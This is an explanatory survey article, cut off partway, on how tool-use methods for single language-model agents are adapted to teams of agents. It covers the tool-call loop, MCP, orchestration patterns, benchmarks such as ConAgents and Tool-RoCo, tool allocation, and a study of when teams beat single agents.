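# Multi-agent tool use: how tool-use methods built for one language model are adapted to several interacting agents

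## How one model uses tools, and what changes with several agents

A language model produces text. It can write a command to send an email or run a test, but another program has to execute it. A tool is such a program, together with a description, given to the model, of what the program does and what input it takes. A tool call is the structured request that the model writes and the software executes. An agent is a language model run in a loop, where it outputs an action, receives the result, and then outputs the next action.

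In multi-agent tool use, several agents share a task, a set of tools, or the things those tools change, such as a code repository or a calendar. Developers built most tool-use methods for a single agent, and these carry over only partly to a group. Someone has to decide how to divide the work, what to tell each agent, how to stop the agents from undoing one another's changes, and whether using a group is worth the extra resources. Most of the experimental evidence on these questions dates from 2025 and 2026.

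### The tool-call loop

The loop starts with a description of each tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used open standard for connecting models to tools, and the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) is the part of its current specification that covers them. There, a description has a name, a plain-language account of the tool's purpose, and a schema, which lists the arguments that the tool accepts and the type of each. The running example is a weather tool. Its name is `get_weather`, its purpose is to fetch the current weather for a place, and it takes one required argument, `location`, which is a piece of text holding a city or a zip code. A model that has this description and a question about New York can write the following call:

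```json
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"location": "New York"}}
```

The software behind the tool looks up the weather and returns a result, trimmed here to its essentials:

```json
{"text": "Temperature: 72°F, Conditions: Partly cloudy", "isError": false}
```

The model takes no part in what happens between the two. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, developer documentation for the company's Claude models, breaks the cycle into five steps:

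1. The application sends the model the user's message and the tool descriptions.
2. The model replies with one or more tool calls.
3. The application runs each call.
4. The application sends a new request containing the original messages, the model's reply and the results.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model replies without calling a tool.

Step 4 matters most for what follows. The application sends the whole conversation again each time, and this growing text is the agent's context, which is everything the model has available when it chooses its next action. A model may write several calls at once, so each call also carries an identifier. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the identifier is used to match each call with its result.

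When a tool call fails, the error message enters the model's context just as a result would. If a model tries to book a flight for a past date, the tool can return today's date and a message that the flight date must be in the future, and the model can correct the date and try again. If the user's permission settings block a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives a longer example, in which an agent has to fix the failing tests for a file named `auth.ts`. The agent runs the tests, and three fail. It reads the file and the tests, edits the file, and runs the tests again, and all three pass. It then writes a closing message with no tool call, which ends the loop. The agent could not have planned the edit at the outset, because the edit depended on the results of the earlier calls.

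### From single calls to days of work

The loop took its familiar form in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which gave Google's PaLM-540B model a few worked examples that alternated written thoughts with actions and their results. For factual questions, the model had three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, and finish with an answer. Thoughts only added text to the context, which the model could use in later steps.

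The gains on factual questions were modest. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two or more Wikipedia passages, thoughts and actions together scored 27.4%, above actions alone (25.7%) but below thoughts alone (29.4%). On Fever, a fact-checking test, the combination scored 60.9% and beat both alternatives. It did much better in a text-based game and a simulated web shop, where its success rates were 34 and 10 percentage points higher than those of systems trained for those tasks. PaLM is long out of date, so these scores are little guide to current models. The failures are more relevant today because they illustrate how a bad entry in the context can throw off every later choice. Of the 50 HotpotQA failures that Yao and colleagues labelled by hand, 23% involved a search that returned nothing useful and 47% were reasoning errors, including cases where the model kept repeating its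 earlier thoughts and actions.

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained the skill into a model instead of prompting for it. They had GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, mark up ordinary web text with possible calls to a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a question-answering system and a translator. They ran all the calls and kept those that passed a simple test:

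L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

L is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next words. L⁺ is the loss when the model has the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of the loss with no call and the loss with a call but no result. The threshold τ sets how much a call and its result must lower the loss for the call to be kept. Schick and colleagues then trained the model on the text with the kept calls included. On questions such as which day of the week it was 30 days ago, its score rose from 3.9 to 27.3.

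Toolformer could not chain tools. The method generated each training call independently, so the training data had no examples of one tool's output becoming another's input, and in testing the researchers allowed at most one call per input. The model therefore could not get today's date from the calendar and then look up a fact for that date, which is the obvious way to answer some questions about facts that change over time.

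Each new data source needed its own connector to a model until Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, published in November 2024, offered a common interface. A developer puts a data source or program behind an MCP server, and any application that follows the standard can list the server's tools and call them. The first specification from the Model Context Protocol (2024) described a tool by its name, description and input schema, and those three fields are still the core of the format. By July 2026, the main MCP software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026). Agent2Agent, a separate standard from Google, covers exchanges between agents.

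The July 2026 release also removed sessions from the protocol, so a server can no longer use the connection to link one call to the next. For instance, a server that keeps a shopping basket returns an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3` when it creates the basket, and the model must include that identifier with every item it adds, which is little extra work for a single agent.

*The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, a survey by Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), describes how research has moved from making single tool calls correctly to managing long chains of them. The models have advanced at least as much. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November announcement of the company's latest models, gives the example of a formalization of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. The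 announcement reports scores of 89.3% on a test of operating a computer and 51.4% on business workflows. The score was only 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance projects, so operating the software is evidently no longer the hard part of such a project.

Anthropic also found that the model can work on loosely specified engineering problems for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, in some cases more than a thousand. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of a task, and it reports back when it finishes. Each subagent runs its own loop, so describing the whole system means describing many loops at once.

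### A formal description of an agent system

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, define an agent system by four components:

*S* = (*A*, *E*, *C*, Ω)

*A* is the set of agents. *E* is the environment they share, such as the files, websites and databases that their tools read and change. *C* is the communication topology, which fixes who can send messages to whom. For example, every agent might be able to message every other, or each might message only an orchestrator, an agent that splits up the task and assembles the results. Ω is the orchestration policy, which determines how the system combines the agents' outputs, whether an orchestrator can overrule the others, whether memory lasts from one round to the next, and when the work stops.

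If *A* has one member, the system is a single-agent system, no matter how many tools the agent has. An agent that criticizes and revises its own draft is still one agent under this definition, because it makes all the choices in one loop.

Each agent, numbered *i*, has four parts of its own. Φᵢ is the language model that does the reasoning. 𝒜ᵢ is the set of actions open to the agent, which here means every tool call it could validly make. Mᵢ is its memory. πᵢ is its decision rule, which the language model puts into effect and which turns a history into a next action. At each step *t*, three things happen:

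αᵢ(t) = πᵢ(hᵢ(t))

oᵢ(t) = E(αᵢ(t))

hᵢ(t+1) = hᵢ(t) ⊕ (αᵢ(t), oᵢ(t))

The history hᵢ(t) contains the task statement, followed by all of agent *i*'s actions and observations so far. In the first line, the decision rule uses this history to choose an action, αᵢ(t). In the second, the environment responds with an observation, oᵢ(t). In the third, ⊕ appends the action and the observation to the history, and the next step begins. If the history becomes too long for the model to read at once, the software truncates it. In the weather example, the call for New York is α and 72°F is *o*.

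Most of the trouble with teams arises because each agent, indexed by *i*, has its own history, and its next action depends only on that history. None of the three equations has a term for a message from another agent. Kim and colleagues leave messages to an orchestration layer outside these equations.

The second line also hides something, since it makes the environment's response depend only on the agent's action. Xu and colleagues, who formalize the single agent, write the state of the environment out:

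Exec(d, u; s) → (f, s′)

When an agent executes tool *d* with arguments *u* in environment state *s*, it receives feedback *f* and the environment moves to a new state, *s*′. In this formulation, the agent's next step starts from *s*′, the state left by its own last call, which is a reasonable simplification when there is only one agent.

### Four assumptions that a second agent breaks

Together, the two formalisms show the single-agent loop's unstated assumptions: there is one history, one writer, and one source of instructions, and results stay true until the next step.

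A single agent has everything it has read and done in one context, at least until the software truncates it. A second agent has its own context, and the two may share only the task. Suppose the first agent creates a shopping basket through MCP. The tool result with the basket's identifier goes into the first agent's context. The second agent has the same tools but can't add an item without that identifier. The identifier is easy to pass on, but what the first agent learned from reading forty files is much harder to share. Kim and colleagues treat this as an unavoidable drawback of teams, because agents have to compress what they know into messages, and compression loses information. The agent writing the message also has to guess what the recipient will need.

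The loop also has no provision for changes made by anyone else. Anthropic's agent software can run read-only calls at the same time, but it runs calls that edit files or execute commands one after another to avoid conflicts. That rule orders only the calls that one agent makes in one turn. A second agent has its own loop, and neither loop coordinates its edits with the other's, so one agent can overwrite the other's work. Even a single agent can run into conflicts if it runs tools in parallel. Xu and colleagues count race conditions, in which the outcome depends on which operation finishes first, among the main threats to the stability of long tool chains.

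With several agents, it is harder to tell which text an agent should treat as an instruction. A single agent's history opens with its task, usually a user's request accompanied by a developer's standing instructions. Both reach the model by known routes, and what follows is mostly tool results, which are meant to inform the agent, not direct it. In a team, a subagent gets its task from another model, and messages from fellow agents arrive as more text in the same context. A line like "the old configuration file is no longer needed" could be a report, a suggestion or an order to delete the file. The equations include no rule for ranking one piece of text above another. If two agents have conflicting goals, perhaps because they serve different users, something outside the loop has to determine which goal takes priority.

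For single agents, the Model Context Protocol already requires applications to treat a tool's annotations, which are notes on how the tool behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Deciding which messages to trust is harder between agents, because an agent often should follow a teammate's instructions.

The last assumption is that a tool's result is still true when the agent relies on it. When the agent in the test-fixing example reports that all the tests pass, it relies on a result from the previous turn, which holds as long as nobody else has changed the code. Even a single agent has no guarantee of this, since the temperature in New York changes and a person could edit the same file. But such changes are usually slow or rare compared with the time between two steps, so a single agent can mostly ignore them.

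A second agent works at the same pace as the first. The first agent's call leaves the environment in state *s*′, the second agent's call changes it again, and the first agent then chooses its next action from a history that still describes *s*′. This can cause harm even when the two agents edit different files. If the second agent renames a function that `auth.ts` depends on, the first agent's passing tests were run on code that has since changed, and no error message appears in its context.

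## Arranging the agents and dividing the tools among them

Before a team of agents starts work, its developer has to decide how requests and results travel between the agents and which tools each agent has. In the notation of Kim and colleagues, the routes belong to the communication topology *C* and the orchestration policy Ω, while the tool lists set the actions 𝒜ᵢ open to each agent. These decisions affect each other because an agent with no tool for editing files can still get a file changed if it can send a request to an agent that has one.

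### Five arrangements

Most current systems use one of five arrangements or a mixture of them. We can compare them using a single request, in which a user complains that an app logs people out after a minute. No agent knows at the start that the cause is a wrong expiry time in `auth.ts`.

In a fixed pipeline, the developer sets the agents' roles and their order in advance. Neubig's *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems* describes the roles in CodeR, a system for repairing software. If an app logs users out unexpectedly, a manager writes a plan, a reproducer writes a script that triggers the logout, and a fault localizer searches the code and lists `auth.ts` as a suspect. An editor then changes the file, and a verifier reports whether the problem is gone. Each agent has its own instructions and whatever the earlier agents passed on, and only the editor can change the app. A developer can easily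 trace afterwards what each agent did, but no role covers a fault outside the files, such as a wrong setting on the server.

A pipeline can also contain a loop. In the simplest pattern in Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a generator produces a draft, and a verifier either accepts it or returns it with comments, up to a fixed number of rounds. A verifier told only to check that the output is good will approve almost anything, so the developer has to specify the criteria for accepting a draft.

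An orchestrator has other agents in its tool list. Schmid (2026), in *How Agents Manage Other Agents*, gives sample calls for this arrangement, and in that format the orchestrator's call for the logout problem might look like this:

```json
{"name": "call_agent",
 "arguments": {
   "agent": "code-searcher",
   "task": "Find where the app sets the session expiry time. Report file and line.",
   "tools": ["read_file", "search_code"]}}
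```

The subagent reads perhaps forty files and returns one sentence naming a line in `auth.ts`. Only that sentence enters the orchestrator's context, in the same form as the result of any other tool. The orchestrator then edits the file, runs the tests and answers the user. The subagent receives nothing from the user's conversation except what the orchestrator wrote in the `task` argument, and in this example it can read files but not write them.

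A plain call of this kind makes the orchestrator wait for the result. Schmid also describes a background version, which returns an identifier at once and delivers the result later as a message, and a version with separate tools for starting agents and collecting their results, so that several can run at the same time. None of these lets the orchestrator correct a subagent while it is working, so if the subagent misreads the task, the orchestrator can detect this only from the result. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses this arrangement to search large codebases. Anthropic identifies the orchestrator as the arrangement's weak point, because subagents can share relevant findings only through it, and details are lost in the summaries.

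A handoff moves control of the conversation from one agent to another. Suppose a support agent receives a user's complaint and recognizes a technical problem. It hands the conversation to a technical agent with different instructions and tools, which asks the user which device is affected and writes the final answer without further involvement from the support agent. *Orchestration and handoffs*, in OpenAI's developer documentation, presents the main design question as whether a specialist should take over replying to the user or only help a manager that keeps that role. Its example is a triage agent that can hand over to a billing agent or a refund agent. A developer can filter the history passed on in a handoff, so the new agent may have less of the conversation than the user assumes.

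In a peer team, the agents have a tool for messaging one another. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes the experimental version that Anthropic added to Claude Code in February 2026. A lead agent starts several teammates, each with its own context, and they share a task list and a mailbox. For the logout problem, the lead might start one teammate to investigate the expiry time, another to check cookies and a third to check server restarts. The teammate that finds the 60-second expiry tells the others, who can try to refute that explanation before anyone reports to the lead. Osmani argues that this helps because a single investigator tends to stay attached to the theory it tried first. The teammates load the project's standing instructions and tools, but not the lead's conversation. They can all edit files unless someone restricts them.

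Message tools give agents more ways to fail. Schmid lists agents that message the wrong teammate, don't report that they have finished, or wait for each other in a circle. The lead agent may miss these failures because it sees only what its teammates report.

Some agents coordinate only by reading and writing a shared database, folder or document, and send each other no messages. For example, one agent reads the server logs and records that the logouts come 60 seconds after login. A second agent finds that entry, searches the code for a 60-second limit, and adds the relevant line of `auth.ts` to the shared store. A third finds both entries and tries a fix. No agent instructs another, and if one stops, the rest can carry on. However, the agents can keep responding to each other's entries until the money runs out. Anthropic therefore recommends an explicit stopping rule, such as a time limit,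 several rounds with no new findings, or one agent assigned to decide when the answer is sufficient.

Anthropic's own list of five patterns omits handoffs and adds a message bus, in which agents subscribe to topics and a router delivers matching events to them. A message bus suits work such as sorting security alerts, where new kinds of event keep appearing, but an event that the router misclassifies can vanish without any error. Anthropic also uses "agent teams" for workers that handle separate parts of a job and cannot easily share findings as they work. The teammates Osmani describes can message one another directly, so the name of an arrangement is a poor guide to what its agents can see.

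Anthropic recommends starting with an orchestrator and subagents, and changing that arrangement only when it visibly falls short. Schmid gives much the same advice, while OpenAI suggests starting with a single agent. All three recommendations are practitioners' judgement, given without measurements. Separate experiments test whether a team beats a single agent.

### ConAgents: separate agents for choosing, executing and correcting

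*Learning to Use Tools via Cooperative and Interactive Agents* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure the benefit of dividing tool use itself among agents. Its system, ConAgents, split the tool-call loop among three agents that ran on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, with different instructions.

The grounding agent chooses the next tool. The execution agent writes code to call it. At step *i*:

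tᵢ = Grounding(x, T, Hᵢ)

cᵢ = Execution(d, tᵢ)

Here *x* is the user's task, *T* is the list of available tools, and Hᵢ is the record of earlier plans and results. The grounding agent turns these into a plan, tᵢ, such as using a search engine to find a film showing on a certain date. The execution agent receives the plan and *d*, the documentation of the chosen tool, but not the user's task or the rest of the tool list. It then writes code, cᵢ. The software runs the code and adds the result to the grounding agent's record.

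The third agent reviews the work of the other two. It can tell the grounding agent that a plan is vague or names a tool that does not exist, and it can compare failed code with the documentation and tell the execution agent what to change. Shi and colleagues tried two schedules. In the automatic schedule, the reviewer checks every plan and every execution, for up to three rounds each. In the adaptive schedule, it steps in only when code fails, determines whether the plan or the code was at fault, and sends its comments to the agent responsible.

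The tests used 54 tools for a film database, 40 tools for the music service Spotify, and a broader collection of tools called ToolBench. For each task, the agents had the tools they needed plus ten chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Method | Films | Spotify | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, one agent | 40.0 | 51.3 | 39.4 |
| ToolLLM, one agent | 68.0 | 61.4 | 66.4 |
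| ToolLLM, up to three attempts | 71.0 | 63.2 | 68.8 |
| RestGPT, several modules | 65.0 | 67.1 | 63.9 |
| ConAgents, adaptive | 78.0 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| ConAgents, automatic | 79.0 | 71.2 | 72.2 |

ToolLLM is a single agent that explores a tree of possible calls and backs out of branches that fail. ConAgents beat ToolLLM, the strongest single-agent method tested, by 11 points on films, 10 on Spotify and 6 on ToolBench. When ToolLLM gets three attempts, the margins shrink to 8, 8 and 3. The gain of up to 14% in the ConAgents abstract matches its lead on films over RestGPT, which already divides the work among several modules.

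The gain probably has little to do with better tool choice. Shi and colleagues also scored how closely each method's sequence of tools matched a reference answer, and on ToolBench the single-agent ToolLLM scored 86.4 against 83.3 for ConAgents. Correcting failed calls seems to have mattered more. Removing the reviewer's comments on execution lowered success by 4 points on films and 6.5 on Spotify, while removing its comments on plans lowered it by only 2 and 3 points. Replacing the reviewer with raw error messages lowered success by about 4 points on each.

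None of the single-agent baselines had an equivalent reviewer, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from using three contexts and how much came from checking the work. A single agent that reviewed its own calls might have achieved much of the same gain. Dividing the work also caused some failures. The reviewer sometimes approved a plan that was clear and plausible but left out an argument the tool required. The execution agent had never received the user's task, so it couldn't fill in the missing value and failed.

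These numbers are outdated because GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, and few developers today would use a separate agent just to turn a plan into a valid call. The reviewing role is still in use, as in Anthropic's generator and verifier.

### Tool-RoCo: switching other agents on and off

The agents in ConAgents did not choose which agents took part. *Tool-RoCo* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could make that choice. The benchmark, released in November 2025, has simulated robots work together on three tasks: taking a cup from a cabinet and setting it and a mug on coasters, packing groceries into a bin, and moving cubes along a row of panels when no robot can reach the whole row.

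Each model chooses from a list of eight or nine tools. Ordinary tools act on the world, for example by picking up or placing an object. Cooperative tools, which are in the same list, activate or disconnect another agent. Zhang and colleagues compared four levels of autonomy, defined by whether one model controls all the robots or each robot has its own model, and by whether the models can switch agents on and off. The table gives the results for GPT-5, the strongest of the four OpenAI models tested.

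| Level | Who chooses the calls | Cooperative tools | Tasks completed | Valid calls in the cabinet task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized cooperation | One model for all robots | No | 3 of 3 | 75.9% |
| Centralized self-organization | One model for all robots | Yes | 3 of 3 | 86.4% |
| Decentralized cooperation | One model per robot | No | 0 of 3 | 21.2% |
| Self-organization | One model per robot, with one active at first | Yes | 2 of 3 | 30.0% |

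A call is valid if the environment can carry it out without breaking a physical constraint or clashing with another robot. In the decentralized cabinet task, GPT-5 picked a real tool 99% of the time, yet only about a fifth of its calls were valid. It could use the tools, but each instance had only a local view of the scene. None of the four models completed any task at the decentralized level. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 completed all three tasks at both centralized levels, so which agents can see the whole scene appears to matter more than which agents may recruit others. Zhang and colleagues ran only five episodes per task, with ten turns each, so the two completions at the self-organizing level are weak evidence that recruiting helps.

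The benchmark's best-known result is that cooperative tools made up only 7.09% of all tools used. The figure comes from a simple ratio:

CT = N_cooperative / N_tools

The ratio is the number of calls that activate or disconnect another agent divided by the total number of tool calls, counted only on the two levels with cooperative tools. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models rarely call on others for help, but the ratio can't support that, because one activation can bring in a partner for the rest of the episode, while every pick and place adds to the denominator. Suppose that one of the three robots in the cabinet task starts active, activates the other two, and the team then makes 28 ordinary calls. The ratio is only 2/30, or 6.7%, even though all three robots have worked together nearly from the start. A team could also raise its ratio by repeatedly disconnecting and reactivating the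 same robot.

The variation between models is more informative. The ratio ran from zero, for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini in some settings, to 26.3% for GPT-5 in the self-organizing cabinet task, which GPT-5 completed. A model that never activates anyone in a task built for several robots has clearly missed something. (A plain average over the 24 published combinations of model, task and level is 4.6%, so the 7.09% presumably gives more weight to runs with more calls.)

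Of the cooperative calls, 96.42% activated an agent and the rest disconnected one. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that models do not know when to disconnect an agent, which wastes tokens because every active agent keeps running. They may be right, but these tasks are a weak test of that claim because they are short and most of them need every robot nearly to the end.

### Ways to divide the tools

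The most common division is by role. An agent's role usually consists of instructions and a matching list of tools. Willison (2026), in *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*, reported that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, comes with subagents named "explorer" and "worker", and that users can define their own. Benkovich and Valkov (2026), in *Agyn*, copy the structure of an engineering team, with agents in roles such as coordination and research.

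Assigning agents roles copied from a human organization may separate tasks that need the same information. Anthropic advises dividing the work by the information each agent needs. In its example of moving a large codebase to a new framework, each agent takes a whole service and handles its dependencies, code changes and tests, because all three require the same knowledge of that service. Every agent then has the same tools and uses them on a different part of the code.

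Another approach lets many agents read but few write. In one of Schmid's examples, a planner, an implementer and a reviewer build a feature together. All three can read files and send messages, but only the implementer can write files or run commands. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, once argued against multi-agent systems altogether. In 2026, it reported success with a narrower class in which "writes stay single-threaded": several agents contribute ideas, but changes are made in a single sequence.

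Write access can also change over time. In the Claude Code teams that Osmani describes, a user can require a teammate to work in read-only mode until the lead approves its plan. Another setting limits the lead to coordination tools, because leads tended to start doing the work themselves instead of waiting for their teammates. Writes to a shared memory can also depend on approval. *Open, Reliable, and Collective* (Dang, Dao and Jiang, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a planner, a generator, a verifier and a composer share a memory, and only results that pass the verifier enter it.

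Dividing tools by write access treats all changes alike, though some are much harder to undo than others. A developer can restore an edited file from the repository's history but can't recall an email or, in most cases, a payment. A team can therefore let several agents make reversible changes and give each irreversible one to a single agent, perhaps with a person's approval. If the tools act on something the developer can copy, such as a set of files but not a customer's bank account, the team can instead isolate the agents. In Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026), a coordinator gives parts of a job to workers that each have a full set of tools on a separate virtual machine. The workers can't damage one another's files, though the coordinator still has to resolve conflicts when it combines their results.

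Tool lists are easy to get wrong. A tool that runs shell commands can also change and delete files, so an agent with a shell is not read-only even if it has no `write_file` tool. Osmani notes that Claude Code's teammates start with the lead's permission settings, and that a user can adjust a teammate's settings only once it is running. If the lead runs with permission checks switched off, its teammates therefore start that way too. A tool list also limits only what an agent does directly. Schmid's reviewer cannot write a file, but it can message the implementer to ask for a change, and the implementer may well comply.

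### Narrow tool sets and their cost

Giving each agent few tools can make it more accurate, because a short list leaves fewer wrong choices and keeps irrelevant descriptions and results out of the context. Osmani argues that models do worse as their context fills up, even well below its limit, so planning notes get in the way of an agent that is fixing a layout bug. Having few tools can also make an agent safer, because an agent with no tool for issuing payments cannot issue a wrong one, however badly it misunderstands its task.

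Neubig, a developer of the OpenHands framework for coding agents, objects that fixed roles work only when the problem fits them. In CodeR, the verifier gives a yes or no, but it can't search the code to check that the fix is complete, because only the fault localizer has the search tools. Similarly, Schmid's reviewer can read the new code but can't run the tests, so it has to rely on the implementer's report that they pass. Neubig proposes instead a single agent with a few general tools for writing code, running it and browsing the web.

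In *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, Soni, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their single agent, OpenHands-Versa, with multi-agent systems. They found that three multi-agent systems for web research had no tool for editing a file, so changing one line of a program meant rewriting the whole program. Two of the three, including OWL, also had no shell. OWL completed 4% of the tasks in The Agent Company, a simulated software firm in which agents handle code, documents and messages from colleagues, while OpenHands-Versa completed 33.1%.

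Most of that gap probably comes from the models. OWL ran on GPT-4o and o3-mini, and OpenHands-Versa on the newer Claude Sonnet 4. An earlier version of OpenHands completed 8.6% of the tasks with GPT-4o and 24% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The closest comparison is therefore between OWL's 4% and the earlier OpenHands' 8.6%. This still favours the single agent with general tools, though the two systems differ in many ways besides their tools.

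A cleaner comparison in the same paper offers evidence on whether extra tools confuse an agent. Soni and colleagues compared OpenHands with OpenHands-Versa, which adds a search tool, a browser that handles images, and a viewer for more kinds of file. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The score rose from 37.2% to 51.2% on GAIA, a test of web research, and from 26.3% to 30.9% on The Agent Company. OpenHands-Versa also had regular planning prompts, so the gains can't all be attributed to the tools. On a set of software repairs, where the new tools were less useful, the score barely changed, from 31.7% to 31.3%, so the longer tool list did no visible harm to the coding work.

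Agents don't have to be specialists to work from a short list of tools. Dang and colleagues kept 42 tools in one toolbox and picked a suitable subset for each task. With GPT-5-mini, a single ReAct-style agent averaged 78.1% across their benchmarks with this toolbox and 74.2% with an older one of 13 tools.

Accuracy is therefore a much weaker reason for narrow roles than it was, and it will probably weaken further as models improve. The safety argument still holds because it depends on what happens when a model picks the wrong tool, not on how often it does. This suggests giving agents broad access to tools that read, limiting access to tools that write, and setting the strictest limits where a change is permanent. Neubig's verifier, for example, needed only to read. Reading private data has its own risks, and Neubig accepts that separate agents make sense where one has privileged information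 or where they act for different people.

The OpenHands developers object to agents that lack the means to do their own part of the job, but they have not rejected teams of agents. OpenHands now includes a tool that lets a main agent delegate work to subagents. In April 2026 its blog also ran a guest post, Geng's *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, which presents a multi-agent system for long coding projects.

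### Eight tools for a refund

Suppose a shop uses three agents to handle refunds. A front-desk agent talks to the customer and calls the other two as subagents. A case agent decides what the customer is owed, and a payments agent sends the money. The shop first gives each of its eight tools to exactly one agent.

| Tool | Effect | First allocation | Revised allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_order` | Reads | Front desk | All three |
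| `track_parcel` | Reads | Case | All three |
| `search_policy` | Reads | Case | All three |
| `get_payment` | Reads | Payments | All three |
| `create_return_label` | Reversible change | Front desk | Front desk |
| `draft_refund` | Reversible change | Case | Case |
| `message_customer` | Irreversible change | Front desk | Front desk |
| `issue_refund` | Irreversible change | Payments | Payments |

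An ordinary request goes smoothly under the first allocation. Suppose a customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived broken. The front-desk agent looks up the order and passes the complaint to the case agent, which confirms the delivery date, finds that the policy allows a full refund for damage, and drafts a $60 refund. The front-desk agent sends the draft's identifier to the payments agent, which checks that the customer paid $60 and has had no earlier refund, then sends the money. Finally, the front-desk agent tells the customer that the refund has been issued.

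The next customer also has a broken kettle, but mentions having two bank cards, one of which they just closed. The shop's policy is to refund the card used for the purchase, or to offer store credit if that card is closed and the customer agrees. The facts needed to apply this policy are now split among three agents. The customer told the front-desk agent about the closed card, but only the case agent can look up the policy, and only the payments agent can find out which card was used.

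If the front-desk agent passes on the news about the card, the case agent can't tell whether it matters. It has to guess, or send back a question that the front-desk agent must take to the payments agent. Worse, the front-desk agent could easily leave the card out of its instructions, because it can't read the policy and has no particular reason to think the card is relevant. The case agent then drafts an ordinary refund. The payments agent finds a valid draft and a matching payment, so it sends $60 to a closed account, even though each agent has acted correctly on the information it had.

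The revised allocation gives every agent the four read-only tools and doesn't change who can use the other four. The front-desk agent can now look up the rule and notice that the closed card matters. The case agent checks the payment record, finds that the closed card paid for the kettle, and drafts a refund as store credit. The front-desk agent asks the customer, who agrees, and the payments agent issues the credit. No additional agent can move money, but more agents handle payment details, so `get_payment` should return only the last four digits of a card. The shop can also build a check into `issue_refund` that rejects any draft exceeding the original payment, whatever the agents have concluded.

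If the customer refuses store credit and asks for a bank transfer, dividing these eight tools differently will not help, because none of them can make a bank transfer. The shop could give the payments agent a general transfer tool, but the agent could then send any amount to any account. A ninth tool that passes the case to staff would handle this request, and others the shop has not thought of, without giving any agent more control over money.

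## Deciding whether a task needs more than one agent

The simpler alternative to a team of agents is one agent with the same task and tools, which researchers call the single-agent baseline. Comparing the two fairly is hard because a team usually makes more model calls, and extra calls can raise a score even if dividing the work doesn't help. A useful comparison therefore has to give both the same amount of computation, or at least report how much each used.

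### 260 configurations on a matched budget

Kim and colleagues, who supplied the formal description of an agent system, kept it equal. The current version of their study covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and an architecture. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5, so all are now more than a year old.

The five architectures were a single agent and four kinds of team, most with three working agents. In an independent team, the agents work alone and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralized team has an orchestrator, the agents in a decentralized team debate as peers, and a hybrid team has an orchestrator and some messages between peers. All five architectures used the same prompts and tools. Kim and colleagues also report matching the total budget, at an average of 4,800 reasoning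 tokens per trial (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write).

The table gives the single agent's average score on each benchmark and the relative change for two of the teams.

| Benchmark | Tools | One agent | Centralized team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 5 | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 3 | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
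| Workbench (office tasks) | 16 | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 7 | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 2 | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 4 | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Scores on Finance-Agent rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, a gain of 28 points, or 80.8% in relative terms. Scores on PlanCraft fell from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative drop of 70.0%. Decentralized teams did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). The average change across all benchmarks and teams was −0.3%.

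The agents' traces suggest why the results at the two extremes differ so much. To craft a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. In Finance-Agent, a single agent worked through news and then company filings, and covered neither well. The team assigned news, filings and operations to separate agents, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

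So the gain seems to depend on whether the parts of a task can proceed separately. Kim and colleagues tried to measure this with a complexity score, but the score is nearly the same for Finance-Agent (0.407), the best case for teams, and PlanCraft (0.419), the worst. The score also partly reflects how much teams hurt performance on each benchmark, so it can't independently predict whether a team will help.

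### The 45% threshold and the tool penalty

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to all 260 configurations to predict scores from the model's capability, the number of tools, the single-agent baseline and several measures of coordination. It explains about 37% of the variation in scores on held-out configurations (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A much simpler regression, using only capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360. The coordination measures add little, perhaps because each has one fixed value per architecture and so provides hardly any information beyond which architecture was used.

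The study's best-known rule is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. It comes from two terms in the regression:

0.040·*a* − 0.236·*b*·*a*

Here *a* is the number of agents, on a logarithmic scale, and *b* is the single-agent baseline score, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Adding agents raises the predicted score only when 0.236·*b* is below 0.040, which means *b* must be below about 0.17. Kim and colleagues convert this threshold to a raw baseline score of about 45%.

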